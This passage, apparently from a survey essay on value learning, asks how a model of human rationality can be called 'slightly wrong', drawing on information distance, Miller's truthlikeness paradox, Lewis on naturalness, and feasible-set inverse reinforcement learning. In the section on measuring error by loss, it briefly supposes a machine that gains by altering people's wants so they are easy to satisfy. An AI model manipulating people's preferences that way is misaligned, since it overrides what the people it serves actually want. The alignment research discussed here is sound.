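A fuller version also infers the agent's beliefs and penalises their complexity. Without that penalty, odd beliefs could explain behaviour in place of odd wants. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that we can always explain an agent's behaviour by supposing it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does, but adds that such an explanation will rarely, if ever, be useful.

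One reader objected to the score because a program that searches explicitly for the best action can be very short. A chess program that examines every possible continuation would need little more than the rules to play perfectly, but it would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. By Kolmogorov complexity, a very simple program can therefore match a grandmaster, and "wants to win" scores close to zero. Kosoy agreed, called the present version a toy model, and expects a realistic one to count computing resources as well as program length.

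Kosoy also conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its utility function, up to rescaling and shifting within small regions of possible histories. A reader asked whether the same policy could remain optimal after a slight change to the utility function, somewhere far from anything the agent would do. Kosoy answered with a counterexample in which everything that follows an action the agent never chooses is given a utility of zero. The agent's policy is still optimal, so its behaviour is consistent with both the old utility function and the new one. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture is false as stated, but thinks another version may be true.

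The most serious difficulty in applying the method to people is that it works best for agents who have little need of a machine's help. Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be more or less accurate only as the agent approaches perfection, when a machine could no longer improve on what the agent does. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of having a machine pursue it more competently. Kosoy's suggested remedies include giving the machine actions or observations that the person lacks. This would help someone who is good at getting what they want but limited by what they can do or observe. It is less clear that it would help Alice, who keeps putting off something she could do today.

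### Credence and closeness

Even a prior that reliably ranked the right model first would not measure how wrong the others are. Suppose one Boltzmann model has *β* = 1, and another has a *β* that matches this to nine decimal places and then continues with thirty arbitrary digits. Specifying those digits takes about 100 bits, so a simplicity prior gives the second model about 10³⁰ times less credence. Yet for the tea drinker, the two models' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion, and the rewards inferred from them rank all policies the same way. By contrast, (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) may differ in complexity by only five bits but imply opposite preferences.

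A learner can calculate an expected error by combining its credences with a distance, but its prior supplies only the credences, so the distance must come from elsewhere. For example, suppose the learner is 97 percent confident in *R* and 3 percent confident in −*R*, and the STARC distance between them is 1. Adopting *R* then gives it an expected error of 0.03.

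## Does nearness depend on the language a model is written in?

A simplicity prior uses description length to score one hypothesis at a time, but description length can also measure the distance between two. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define the distance between two objects as the length of the shortest program that turns each into the other. This distance is arguably more natural than most. But it puts any model of Alice very close to one in which she wants exactly the opposite, and it changes with the programming language.

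### Converting one model into another

Let *K*(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*. This is not yet a distance, because it can be very different in the two directions. A tiny program can erase a novel, but no tiny program can write the novel on a blank page. Bennett and colleagues therefore require a single program that works both ways. For two random strings of 1,000 bits, it can record at each place whether the strings differ, which takes about 1,000 bits. They prove that in general

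distance(*x*, *y*) ≈ the larger of *K*(*x* | *y*) and *K*(*y* | *x*)

with an error that grows only logarithmically. Bauwens (2020), in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, proved that no constant bounds this error for all strings. The triangle inequality holds to within a constant.

The claim that information distance is natural rests on another theorem. Bennett and colleagues consider all the distances that a computer can approximate from above, by finding more and more similarities, and that allow only a limited number of objects near any given one. Information distance is the smallest of these, up to a constant, so two objects that are close by any distance in this class are also close in information distance.

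The paper's definition applies to a planner and a reward function because we can write them as a string, though the paper does not discuss models of people. We are inferring the implications for value learning from this definition, not reporting a published result.

A program that negates both parts of (*p*, *R*) produces (−*p*, −*R*), and running it again restores the original pair. In an ordinary language, this program might take 30 bits. Suppose a psychologist improves a crude model of Alice by adding a thousand biases, each measured to about one part in a thousand. Each measurement takes about ten bits, so if the crude model doesn't help predict the measurements, the improved model is about 10,000 bits away from it. By this measure, adding the biases is a far larger change than reversing everything Alice wants, even though the crude and improved models may agree completely about what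 she wants.

The degenerate decompositions of Alice's behaviour, in which she wants nothing, wants exactly what she does or hates everything she does, are also within a few bits of one another. This is because a short program can extract her policy from any of them and build the others. Their distance from a sensible decomposition depends on how much information is needed to get from her policy to it. Armstrong thinks a lot is needed. If Kokotajlo's Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, very little is needed, and the degenerate decompositions are all close to the true one. So the assumption that would let a simplicity prior find the right model would also make information distance almost useless for measuring how wrong the others are.

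Bennett and colleagues illustrate why their distance behaves like this with the positive and negative prints of a black-and-white photograph. The prints differ at every point yet look alike to us, so counting the points that differ is a poor measure of similarity. Someone trying to recognise a face would want the two prints to count as close. But a reward function and its negative are related in much the same way, and a value learner that confuses them has made the worst mistake it can. Information distance detects every kind of similarity, so a small distance doesn't guarantee similarity in any particular respect. The theorem also doesn't connect information distance to STARC distances, which fall outside the class it covers because they put infinitely many reward functions within 1 of each other.

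### A language in which the truth is "0"

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, but Bennett and colleagues prove that the distances in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every pair of objects. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It hardly matters for two very large files with little in common, but it can matter a great deal when the lengths being compared differ by only a few bits.

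Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be as large as we like. One could design a language that writes the correct planner and reward function as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long description. A simplicity prior based on this language would pick the correct pair immediately, but only because the designer had built that answer into the language.

The same trick works on distances. We can define a language in which the program "0" swaps the crude model of Alice for the improved one and vice versa, and every other program is an ordinary program with a million 1s in front. This language can still compute anything an ordinary one can. In it, the two models of Alice are one bit apart, and a model and its negation are 1,000,030 bits apart. The order of these two distances has reversed, although no distance has changed by more than about a million bits, as the theorem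 requires.

Nobody would choose this language. Armstrong and Mindermann think a reasonable language should be able to express a double negation briefly, and in any language that can, the model with opposite wants will be close. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because a wrong hypothesis keeps making mistakes until they outweigh the constant. But decompositions of the same complete policy all make the same predictions, so no amount of data can correct a bad choice of language.

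### Can one false theory be nearer the truth than another?

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in the 1970s. Most scientific theories have turned out to be false, so anyone who believes that science progresses has to say how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. This seems easy in some cases. There are eight planets, and someone who says nine is closer than someone who says nine billion. A model of human rationality is also a false theory, so if no false theory is closer to the truth than any other, no such model is "slightly wrong".

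The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes the first attempt to define closeness to the truth, by Karl Popper. On Popper's account, a theory gets closer to the truth if it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false ones without losing true ones. David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved in 1974 that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Suppose a false theory implies some falsehood *f*, and also a truth *t* that its rival does not imply. Then it also implies "*f* and *t*", which is false and which the rival does not imply, so a false theory cannot gain a true consequence without also gaining a false one.

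Tichý proposed counting mistakes about basic facts instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and Theory B is that it is cold, dry and still. A contains one mistake and B contains three, so A looks closer to the truth.

Miller replied by describing the same weather in different words. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

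| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Mistakes | Hot? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Theory A | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No | No | No | 3 |
| Theory B | No | No | No | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Now B looks closer. We cannot object that the new words are defined in terms of the old ones, because the old words can equally be defined in terms of the new ones. For example, it is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan, or neither.

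Miller (1975) extended the argument to measurements in *The accuracy of predictions*. In an example that Popper published, the true values of two quantities are *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. One theory predicts 0.1 and 1, and another predicts 0.15 and 1.225, so the first is closer on both. But we can describe the same situation by *p* = *y* − 2*x* and *q* = 2*y* − 3*x*, whose true values are 1 and 2. The first theory implies 0.8 and 1.7, while the second implies 0.925 and 2, so the second is closer on both. Popper wrote that one was tempted to say physics was "tottering", but he did not believe that it was.

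Squared errors in reward parameters, which Hong and colleagues use, have the same weakness. If the parameters were *x* and *y*, the first estimate would have a squared error of 0.01 and the second 0.073. If the parameters were *p* and *q* instead, the errors would be 0.13 and 0.006. The way the experimenter writes the reward function can therefore change which of two learners has the smaller error.

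### The same argument about a person

Miller's argument also applies to models of people, though the literature on truthlikeness is not about them. His example is easy to dismiss because nobody needs the word "Minnesotan", but when we describe people, we use both vocabularies every day.

Suppose someone wants tea, and picks tea both at home and at work. We could describe them by what they want and what they pick in each place, or by what they want and whether they get it in each place, which is a simple way of saying how rational they are. "Gets what they want at home" means they pick tea at home if and only if they want tea, so it has the same form as "Minnesotan".

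Consider two false models of this person:

- The *contrary* model has someone who wants coffee but picks tea in both places.
- The *coffee* model has someone who wants coffee and picks coffee in both places.

When the models are written in terms of wants and choices, the contrary model makes one mistake and the coffee model makes three. When they are written in terms of wants and rationality, the counts are reversed. The coffee model then makes only one mistake, because it is right that the person gets what they want.

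Observation would rule out the coffee model, since the person never picks coffee. The contrary model, which corresponds to the negated pair (−*p*, −*R*), fits every observation. It is as close to the truth as a false model can be in one vocabulary and as far away as possible in the other.

### Are some properties more natural than others?

One response to Miller is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" pick out real divisions in nature, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not. On this view, we should count mistakes only in the natural vocabulary. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), used natural properties to deal with a problem very like the language that writes the truth as "0". For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate *F* that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory can then be written as "everything is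 *F*". Lewis proposed comparing the simplicity of theories only when their basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. He admitted that it was still hard to say what makes a formulation simple, but thought the problem was no longer insoluble.

Lewis also applied the idea to people, more than thirty years before Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Suppose an account of someone's beliefs and desires fits everything they would do after any evidence. Suppose also that they would have the same evidence and behave the same way in two possible worlds, but everything they never observe is pleasant in one and horrible in the other. If we swap the probabilities and values the account gives these two worlds, it still fits, but it may now describe someone who wants the unseen parts of the world to be horrible.

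Lewis appealed to a principle of charity to exclude such accounts. Under this principle, we should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. This includes a presumption in favour of natural properties, so we should assume, for example, that people want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis took this presumption to be part of what it means to have a desire at all, rather than a discovery about human psychology.

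If Lewis is right, naturalness counts against some of the absurd models of Alice. A reward for doing exactly what she does, in every situation, is a huge list with nothing in common between its items. But naturalness does little against the model with opposite wants. A desire for a short life involves the same property as a desire for a long one. To exclude it we need the rest of the principle of charity, which draws on our judgement of what it is reasonable to want. That is a normative assumption. (The application to Alice is an inference, but Lewis also thought that fit with behaviour was not enough.)

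In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's account of meaning only because it affects what is reasonable. Weatherson separates the properties that are metaphysically fundamental from those we can safely generalise about. Colours are not fundamental, yet we easily generalise from some green emeralds to others. Being an electron is much more fundamental, but unless we knew that, we could not justifiably assume that the next electron will have the same mass as the last. If Weatherson is right that the two kinds of property differ, even a complete physics would not settle which vocabulary to use for wants and mistakes.

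Psychology might offer a better way to choose a language. If wants and habits turned out to depend on separate mechanisms in the brain, that would be a reason to count errors about each separately. But Stuart Armstrong thinks our shared assumptions about one another are evolutionary kludges, which suggests that no such tidy division exists. The tea drinker example raises a further difficulty, because "picks tea" and "gets what they want" both seem natural enough descriptions.

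We might not need to know which vocabulary is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could use evidence about which properties are real to assign each vocabulary a probability, then weight the distances by those probabilities. If the two vocabularies were equally probable, the contrary model and the coffee model would both be at a distance of 2, the average of 1 and 3. But the result depends on the probabilities, and it is unclear what evidence would settle them in the case of people.

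*Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (Fitelson 2011) applies Miller's argument to degrees of belief, which some philosophers score by how close they are to 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Fitelson does not see how to argue that these numbers are more natural than the alternatives, since truth doesn't seem to have a numerical size. The same doubt applies to rewards, since scaling and potential shaping change the numbers but not the preferences.

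Tichý gave a more radical answer: he denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possible state of the weather is defined partly by how close it lies to the others, so a vocabulary with different distances describes different states. Miller's reversal then involves no contradiction. But people who use different vocabularies can no longer compare their theories. A psychologist who described the tea drinker by wants and choices could not even disagree with one who described the tea drinker by wants and rationality, though each could work out everything the other had written down.

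### Measuring errors against uncertainty

In *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (2023), John Eyre argues that Miller's argument goes wrong by leaving out uncertainty. A difference of 0.1 is large if the instrument is accurate to 0.01 and negligible if it is accurate only to 10. Eyre therefore divides each error by its uncertainty, taking account of any correlations. If *x* and *y* have equal and independent uncertainties, the second theory in Popper's example fits about 7.3 times worse than the first. Translating to *p* and *q* changes the uncertainties as well as the predictions. A circle of equally likely values around the truth becomes a long, thin ellipse, and the ratio between the two theories' errors stays the same.

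In *Corroboration and uncertainty*, Eyre (2024) does the same for the weather, after replacing yes and no with 1 and −1. With equal and independent uncertainties about heat, rain and wind, Theory A has a misfit of 4 and Theory B a misfit of 12 in both vocabularies. However, Eyre acknowledges that a different choice of uncertainties would reverse the ranking. If they were equal and independent for "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", B would have the smaller misfit. The uncertainties determine the ranking, as naturalness did in the previous answer, but they have the advantage that scientists can often measure them.

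We can also measure how far a model is from a person's behaviour in standard errors. If someone chooses tea on 73 of 100 mornings, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points. A model that predicts 70 percent is less than one standard error away, and one that predicts 50 percent is about five away. KL divergence between predicted choices is similarly useful because it doesn't change when we rename a model's parameters.

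Nothing comparable exists for what a person wants. A learner can calculate how uncertain its estimate is only by assuming a model of the human, and the contrary model gives an equally precise estimate with the opposite sign. Eyre's method therefore helps us measure the distance between two models' predictions, but not between their accounts of the person.

### Nearness for a purpose

Eyre also considers theories that are each better in some respects, and concludes that the choice between them depends on what the predictions are for. This suggests a way to deal with Miller's example without assuming that any vocabulary is natural. A farmer waiting for a reservoir to fill needs to know whether it will rain, and Theory A is right about that. A gardener whose seeds scorch in hot, dry soil and rot in cold, wet soil, but do well otherwise, needs to know whether the weather will be Minnesotan. Theory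 B predicts that correctly even though it is wrong about both the heat and the rain.

Applying the same idea to the tea drinker separates questions that a single distance would combine. A café that needs to know how much tea to order can use the contrary model without loss, while the coffee model would leave it with the wrong stock. A machine deciding whether to let the person choose does better with the coffee model, which correctly implies that they get what they want. A machine that chooses for them will pick the wrong drink with either model, since in both the person wants coffee.

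Once we have fixed the purpose, nearness no longer depends on the language a model is written in. The café loses the same amount of money whether we describe its customers by their choices or by their rationality. STARC distances are justified largely in this way, by their bounds on regret. But we can only use a purpose to rank models of a person if we can tell how well each model serves it. The café can check its stock at the end of the day, but to judge the choice of the machine that picks the drink, we need to know what the person wanted.

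## Which added assumptions give "small error" a usable meaning?

We cannot determine what someone wanted from a record of their actions alone, so any test of a value learner has to get that information from an assumption. Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption and simplicity is too weak, but many others lie between them. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward function would let a learner work out the rest from enough data.

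### Believing what people say

A normative assumption separates decompositions that predict the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong has proposed assuming that people tell the truth when they express regret (in the everyday sense, not a shortfall in reward). Suppose someone has an even chance of getting a sword or an iPhone as a present. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Someone who preferred the iPhone and liked complaining about it could behave the same way, but if expressions of regret are truthful, this person prefers the sword.

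The person could still be anti-rational, wanting the sword and trying to lie about it but failing completely. To make this less likely, Armstrong gives the person a way to affect which present they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are glad to have it, one rational planner explains both actions. The alternative, a planner that succeeds at getting presents but fails at lying, takes longer to describe. Occam's razor could not distinguish a reward function from its opposite before, but it becomes useful once an assumption about regret has settled which present the person prefers.

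The assumption fails when people are being polite. Someone who gets an iPhone from a formal relative will probably say they love it even if they don't. A rule for when to believe expressions of regret would need many such exceptions, and each one would make the theory longer and weaken the argument from simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people whether regret is likely to be genuine in various situations, which means trusting those answers instead.

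### A few labelled mistakes

People mostly agree about some mistakes. Almost everyone who hears about anchoring, for example, considers it a bias rather than a value. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) imagines giving a learner a few labelled examples of this kind. Psychology papers and novels contain many more claims about what people want and where they go wrong, but a learner without normative assumptions can treat them only as more behaviour to predict. If all goes well, the learner works out from the labels roughly what a preference is, and can then use those claims as evidence.

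People's labels of what is a mistake also give "slightly wrong" a measurable meaning. We could hold some labels back when fitting a model of human rationality, then count how many of them the model gets wrong.

A low count would be reassuring only for cases similar to the ones people had judged. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, some biases are more like preferences than like other biases. Anchoring is formally close to a matter of taste, and the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A learner might then match every label and still be badly wrong about other cases. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help an image classifier whose training pictures had the wrong labels.

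A reader, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Alice might relax for eight days but approve of a plan to start work on the first day. If we assume she wants the same things in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This method can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally, and Martin expected it would still need some labels.

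### A short rule for a complicated want

Armstrong had worried that excluding every bad decomposition would amount to specifying the right one by hand. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* explains how we might avoid this. A rule could search an agent's program for a reward function, a planner that uses it, and a guarantee that the agent acts by running this planner on this reward function. The rule would return the reward function if it found all three, and zero otherwise. The rule can be far shorter than the reward function it finds.

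No rule of this kind can work on every program, because what a program does can be hidden. This rule would return zero for a human brain. Armstrong hopes for a longer rule, with many assumptions about how people work, that would return something reasonable for humans, regardless of what it returned for anything else. This shows that the right assumptions could be much simpler than human values, but not that anyone knows how to write them down.

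### Reading the poker player's mind

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker player, another Alice, shows how information about an agent's internal workings could help such a rule. Only one of the 990 hands her opponent, Bob, could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Her decision to call is therefore consistent with wanting to win money or wanting to please Bob by letting him win.

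*Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that her behaviour in other situations, such as after she glimpses Bob's cards, would not settle the question by itself, because we would still be interpreting it through our usual assumptions about people. Without those assumptions, an agent could want Bob but always act exactly like someone who wants money.

The two can still differ inside. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives a program that calculates

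P_win = *a* · *h*₁(cards) + (1 − *a*) · *h*₂(Bob's behaviour)

and calls if the result is above 0.5. Here *h*₁ estimates her chance of winning as if Bob had a random hand, *h*₂ estimates it from how he is playing, and *a* is the weight she gives to the cards. If she instead called when the result was below 0.5, she would be trying to lose. So if we can read the program, an error about *a* is an error about how she judges her chances, while an error about the direction of the final comparison is an error about what she wants. Behaviour alone did not let us separate these.

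The name P_win doesn't establish that the variable represents her chance of winning, though. If we call it P_lose, the same program describes someone who wants to lose and always gets her chances backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols inside a system get their meaning. We could check whether the variable rises when her cards are good, but to conclude that it represents winning, we must assume that people's internal estimates tend to be right, which is another assumption about rationality. Brain scans might help with people, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts.

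In a discussion of the non-human Alice, Armstrong proposed looking in the brain for "proto-preferences", a person's mental models of situations along with labels marking some outcomes as better than others. A critic considered this the most promising approach to value learning but raised several problems. When you think about a friend, your brain contains a model of the friend's preferences as well as your own, so we need a way to tell whose labels are whose. We would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to do this within ten years, and Armstrong agreed that it was mostly science fiction for now.

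### Tasks with a known reward

Another approach is to give people tasks with known goals, learn how they plan, and then use that planner to infer what they want elsewhere. With a set of such tasks, we can see how the planner responds to several reward functions, which ordinary behaviour doesn't show, and measure the weighted distance between person and model.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people as having false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, but planning nearly optimally given those beliefs. One task is not enough to infer the beliefs, because a learner could explain anything the person did by supposing they believed that every action led straight to the goal. That explanation is much harder to maintain across several tasks with different goals.

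In simulations, a standard learner that assumed the simulated user's beliefs were correct failed to recover the rewards. A learner that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than one that had first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The players acted as if the game were slower than it was. When a computer used this to infer where they were trying to go and correct their controls, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

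Reddy and colleagues could not check the inferred beliefs directly, so they used the improvement in landings as evidence. That works for a game with an agreed goal. If the goal were not agreed, a player who wanted to crash would look much like one who underestimated gravity.

Some tasks outside the laboratory also have a fairly clear reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let the researchers infer what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances.

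The main risk, as Shah and colleagues recognised, is that a planner learned on such tasks may not apply to very different ones. For example, a person's errors when landing a spacecraft may do little to explain why they put off writing a paper.

### Limiting how much people lose

We could also stop trying to describe people's mistakes and only limit how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function *R* that satisfies

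(best possible value under *R*) − (value of the person's policy under *R*) ≤ *ε*

The result is a *feasible set* of reward functions instead of a single answer.

Suppose someone drinks tea on 73 percent of mornings and coffee on the rest, and we assume that their choices cost them at most ten cents a morning on average. If they prefer tea, they lose out when they drink coffee, so they can prefer tea by at most 0.10 / 0.27, or 37 cents. If they prefer coffee, they lose out when they drink tea, so they can prefer coffee by at most 0.10 / 0.73, or 14 cents. We get this range without assuming anything about habit or responsiveness.

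The range still includes a preference for tea, a preference for coffee, and indifference. No limit on losses can exclude indifference, since someone who doesn't care which drink they get loses nothing. We could instead assume that the person loses at most a third of the difference in value between the drinks. This would rule out a preference for coffee, because a coffee lover would be losing 73 percent of that difference. But it would do so only by assuming that people mostly get what they want.

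Either limit may be wrong. Someone who prefers coffee by 50 cents but drinks tea from habit loses about 37 cents a morning, so a ten-cent limit would rule out the true explanation without any sign of the error.

With several people, the method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy everyone's limit. If the limits are right, more people can only narrow the set. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a standard maximum-entropy learner.

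The method therefore works even if nobody acts almost perfectly, as long as everyone shares the same goal. That assumption is reasonable for finding a route but not for values in general. The method also needs the limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring the learner's performance, but doing this for a value learner again requires some way to measure performance.

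### Choosing from the set

A machine that has a set of reward functions still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the existing methods into three groups, and the tea drinker's range from 37 cents for tea to 14 cents for coffee shows how they differ:

- *Best-case* methods pick any reward function in the set and hope it is right. The machine could end up always serving tea or always serving coffee.
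- *Worst-case* methods minimise the largest possible loss. Here the machine would serve tea 73 percent of the time, which limits the loss to ten cents.
- *Average* methods minimise the expected loss. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 12 cents in favour of tea, so the machine would always serve tea.

A machine that optimizes for the worst case does exactly what the person does, and its only guarantee is the error limit we assumed. To do better than the person, it needs a further assumption, such as how likely each reward function is.

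Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, but show that the usual way of calculating it is biased. Giving equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others, so they propose weights that make policies equally likely to be optimal. As in Miller's weather example, the result depends on which description we spread the weight evenly over, in this case reward functions or policies.

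Their method also assumes that the learner knows the correct human model, so it deals with the ambiguity that remains when the model is right, but not with errors in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that if we allowed every possible planner, the set would contain every reward function with values from −1 to 1. The average reward would then be zero for everything, and the machine would have no reason to choose one action over another.

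### What economists assume

Economists who estimate preferences from choices over time usually get a single answer by making stronger assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, they often assume that people's beliefs about the world are correct, that the researcher knows the discount rate, and that the unseen influences on each choice follow a particular distribution. They may also assume that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor, in every situation.

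The anchor is a strong assumption. Suppose researchers studying when people retire set the reward for being retired to zero for healthy and ill people alike. If illness makes retirement worse, the model can still fit the data perfectly, but it will give the wrong rewards for working. It may mispredict what people would do if a new treatment changed their chances of falling ill.

Other predictions do not depend on the anchor. Reward functions that differ only by potential shaping remain equivalent if we add the same bonus to each. If a bonus for staying at work is worth a known amount to people, and nothing else changes, all these reward functions predict the same number of people staying. Rawat and Rust report proofs that important classes of predictions are robust in this way. The inferred rewards may therefore be wrong without changing the answer to the question we are asking.

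### Measuring error by what it costs

This suggests defining a small error as one that does little harm in the environment where we intend to use the reward function. Hong and colleagues considered measuring errors this way, but concluded that no bound is possible without knowing something about the new environment. They argue that some environments will always amplify small disagreements between the inferred reward and the true one.

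Suppose a machine estimates that one job is better for someone than another by 0.01 a day, when it is actually worse by 0.01 a day. If the job lasts a day, the person loses 0.01 by taking it. If the choice is permanent and the daily discount factor is 0.99, the total discounted loss is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99), or 1.

Hong and colleagues' conclusion is a little too strong. If no reward is off by more than *ε*, and the discount factor *γ* is fixed, the loss in any environment is at most 2*ε* / (1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.99, this bound is 200*ε*. But the limit on reward error has to hold for every reward, including those in situations where nobody has observed the person. Hong and colleagues measure errors in the parameters of the reward function, and a small change in a parameter can have a large effect on some rewards. The bound also applies to the total loss, so if the person's preferences are weak,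 a loss within the bound may still be everything at stake.

If we know where the machine will act, we can calculate its largest possible loss over a feasible set of reward functions. This calculation doesn't require a distance between planners or depend on how we write the model. We still can't check that the set contains the true reward function, but we can see how much each added assumption reduces the largest possible loss.

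Measuring error by loss can also fail if the machine can change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that assigns a small probability to a person's altered wants being their real ones. The machine may then expect to gain by giving the person wants that are very easy to satisfy. We have to decide which wants count before we can call this a loss.

### Are there facts about what people want?

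Talk of error assumes that there is a true reward function. Armstrong (2019) denies this in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. On this view, to say that someone has certain preferences is to take a stance towards that person rather than to state a fact about the world.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how we predict things by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Armstrong argues that we attribute preferences to people to know what would satisfy them, rather than to predict them. Attributing preferences feels like discovering them because we use the same empathy to predict people and to judge what they want. But a superintelligent machine could predict everyone perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong".

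Armstrong wrote this in reply to a reader who thought simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who is good at pursuing good outcomes from one who is bad at pursuing bad ones. The poker program partly supports the reader, because two players can act alike while different processes produce their choices, and which process each player uses is a fact. If a brain contained something that tracked how good each outcome was and guided choices accordingly, it would be strange to call this only a stance. Armstrong's own proposal to look for proto-preferences relies on brains containing something like this.

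But people may not have anything as neat as a reward function. Rohin Shah, whose experiments assumed that people have a planning module, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that "planning module" belongs in scare quotes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human preferences, partly because people construct their preferences and have values they cannot compare on a single scale. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which changing the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. Even if neuroscientists found a signal that drove someone's choices, we would still have to decide whether a machine should satisfy it. For example, the signal that drives Bob the smoker to his next cigarette may not reflect what he wants in the sense that matters.

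On the most plausible view, facts about how a brain produces choices may rule out many decompositions that behaviour cannot, but which parts of that process count as wants is at least partly up to us.

If so, it still makes sense to call a human model slightly wrong, but the standard is people's considered judgements about wants and mistakes. Armstrong points out that how people model each other's values is a fact about the world that a machine could learn. The critic in the discussion of Alice objected that our current judgements may be wrong, and would reject any machine that acted on them just because we now hold them. A standard based on what people would conclude after more thought and information meets this objection, but it is much harder to measure. It may also be inexact, because if thoughtful people still disagreed about whether Alice's idle days were a mistake, no further data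 about Alice would settle which of two models was closer to the truth.
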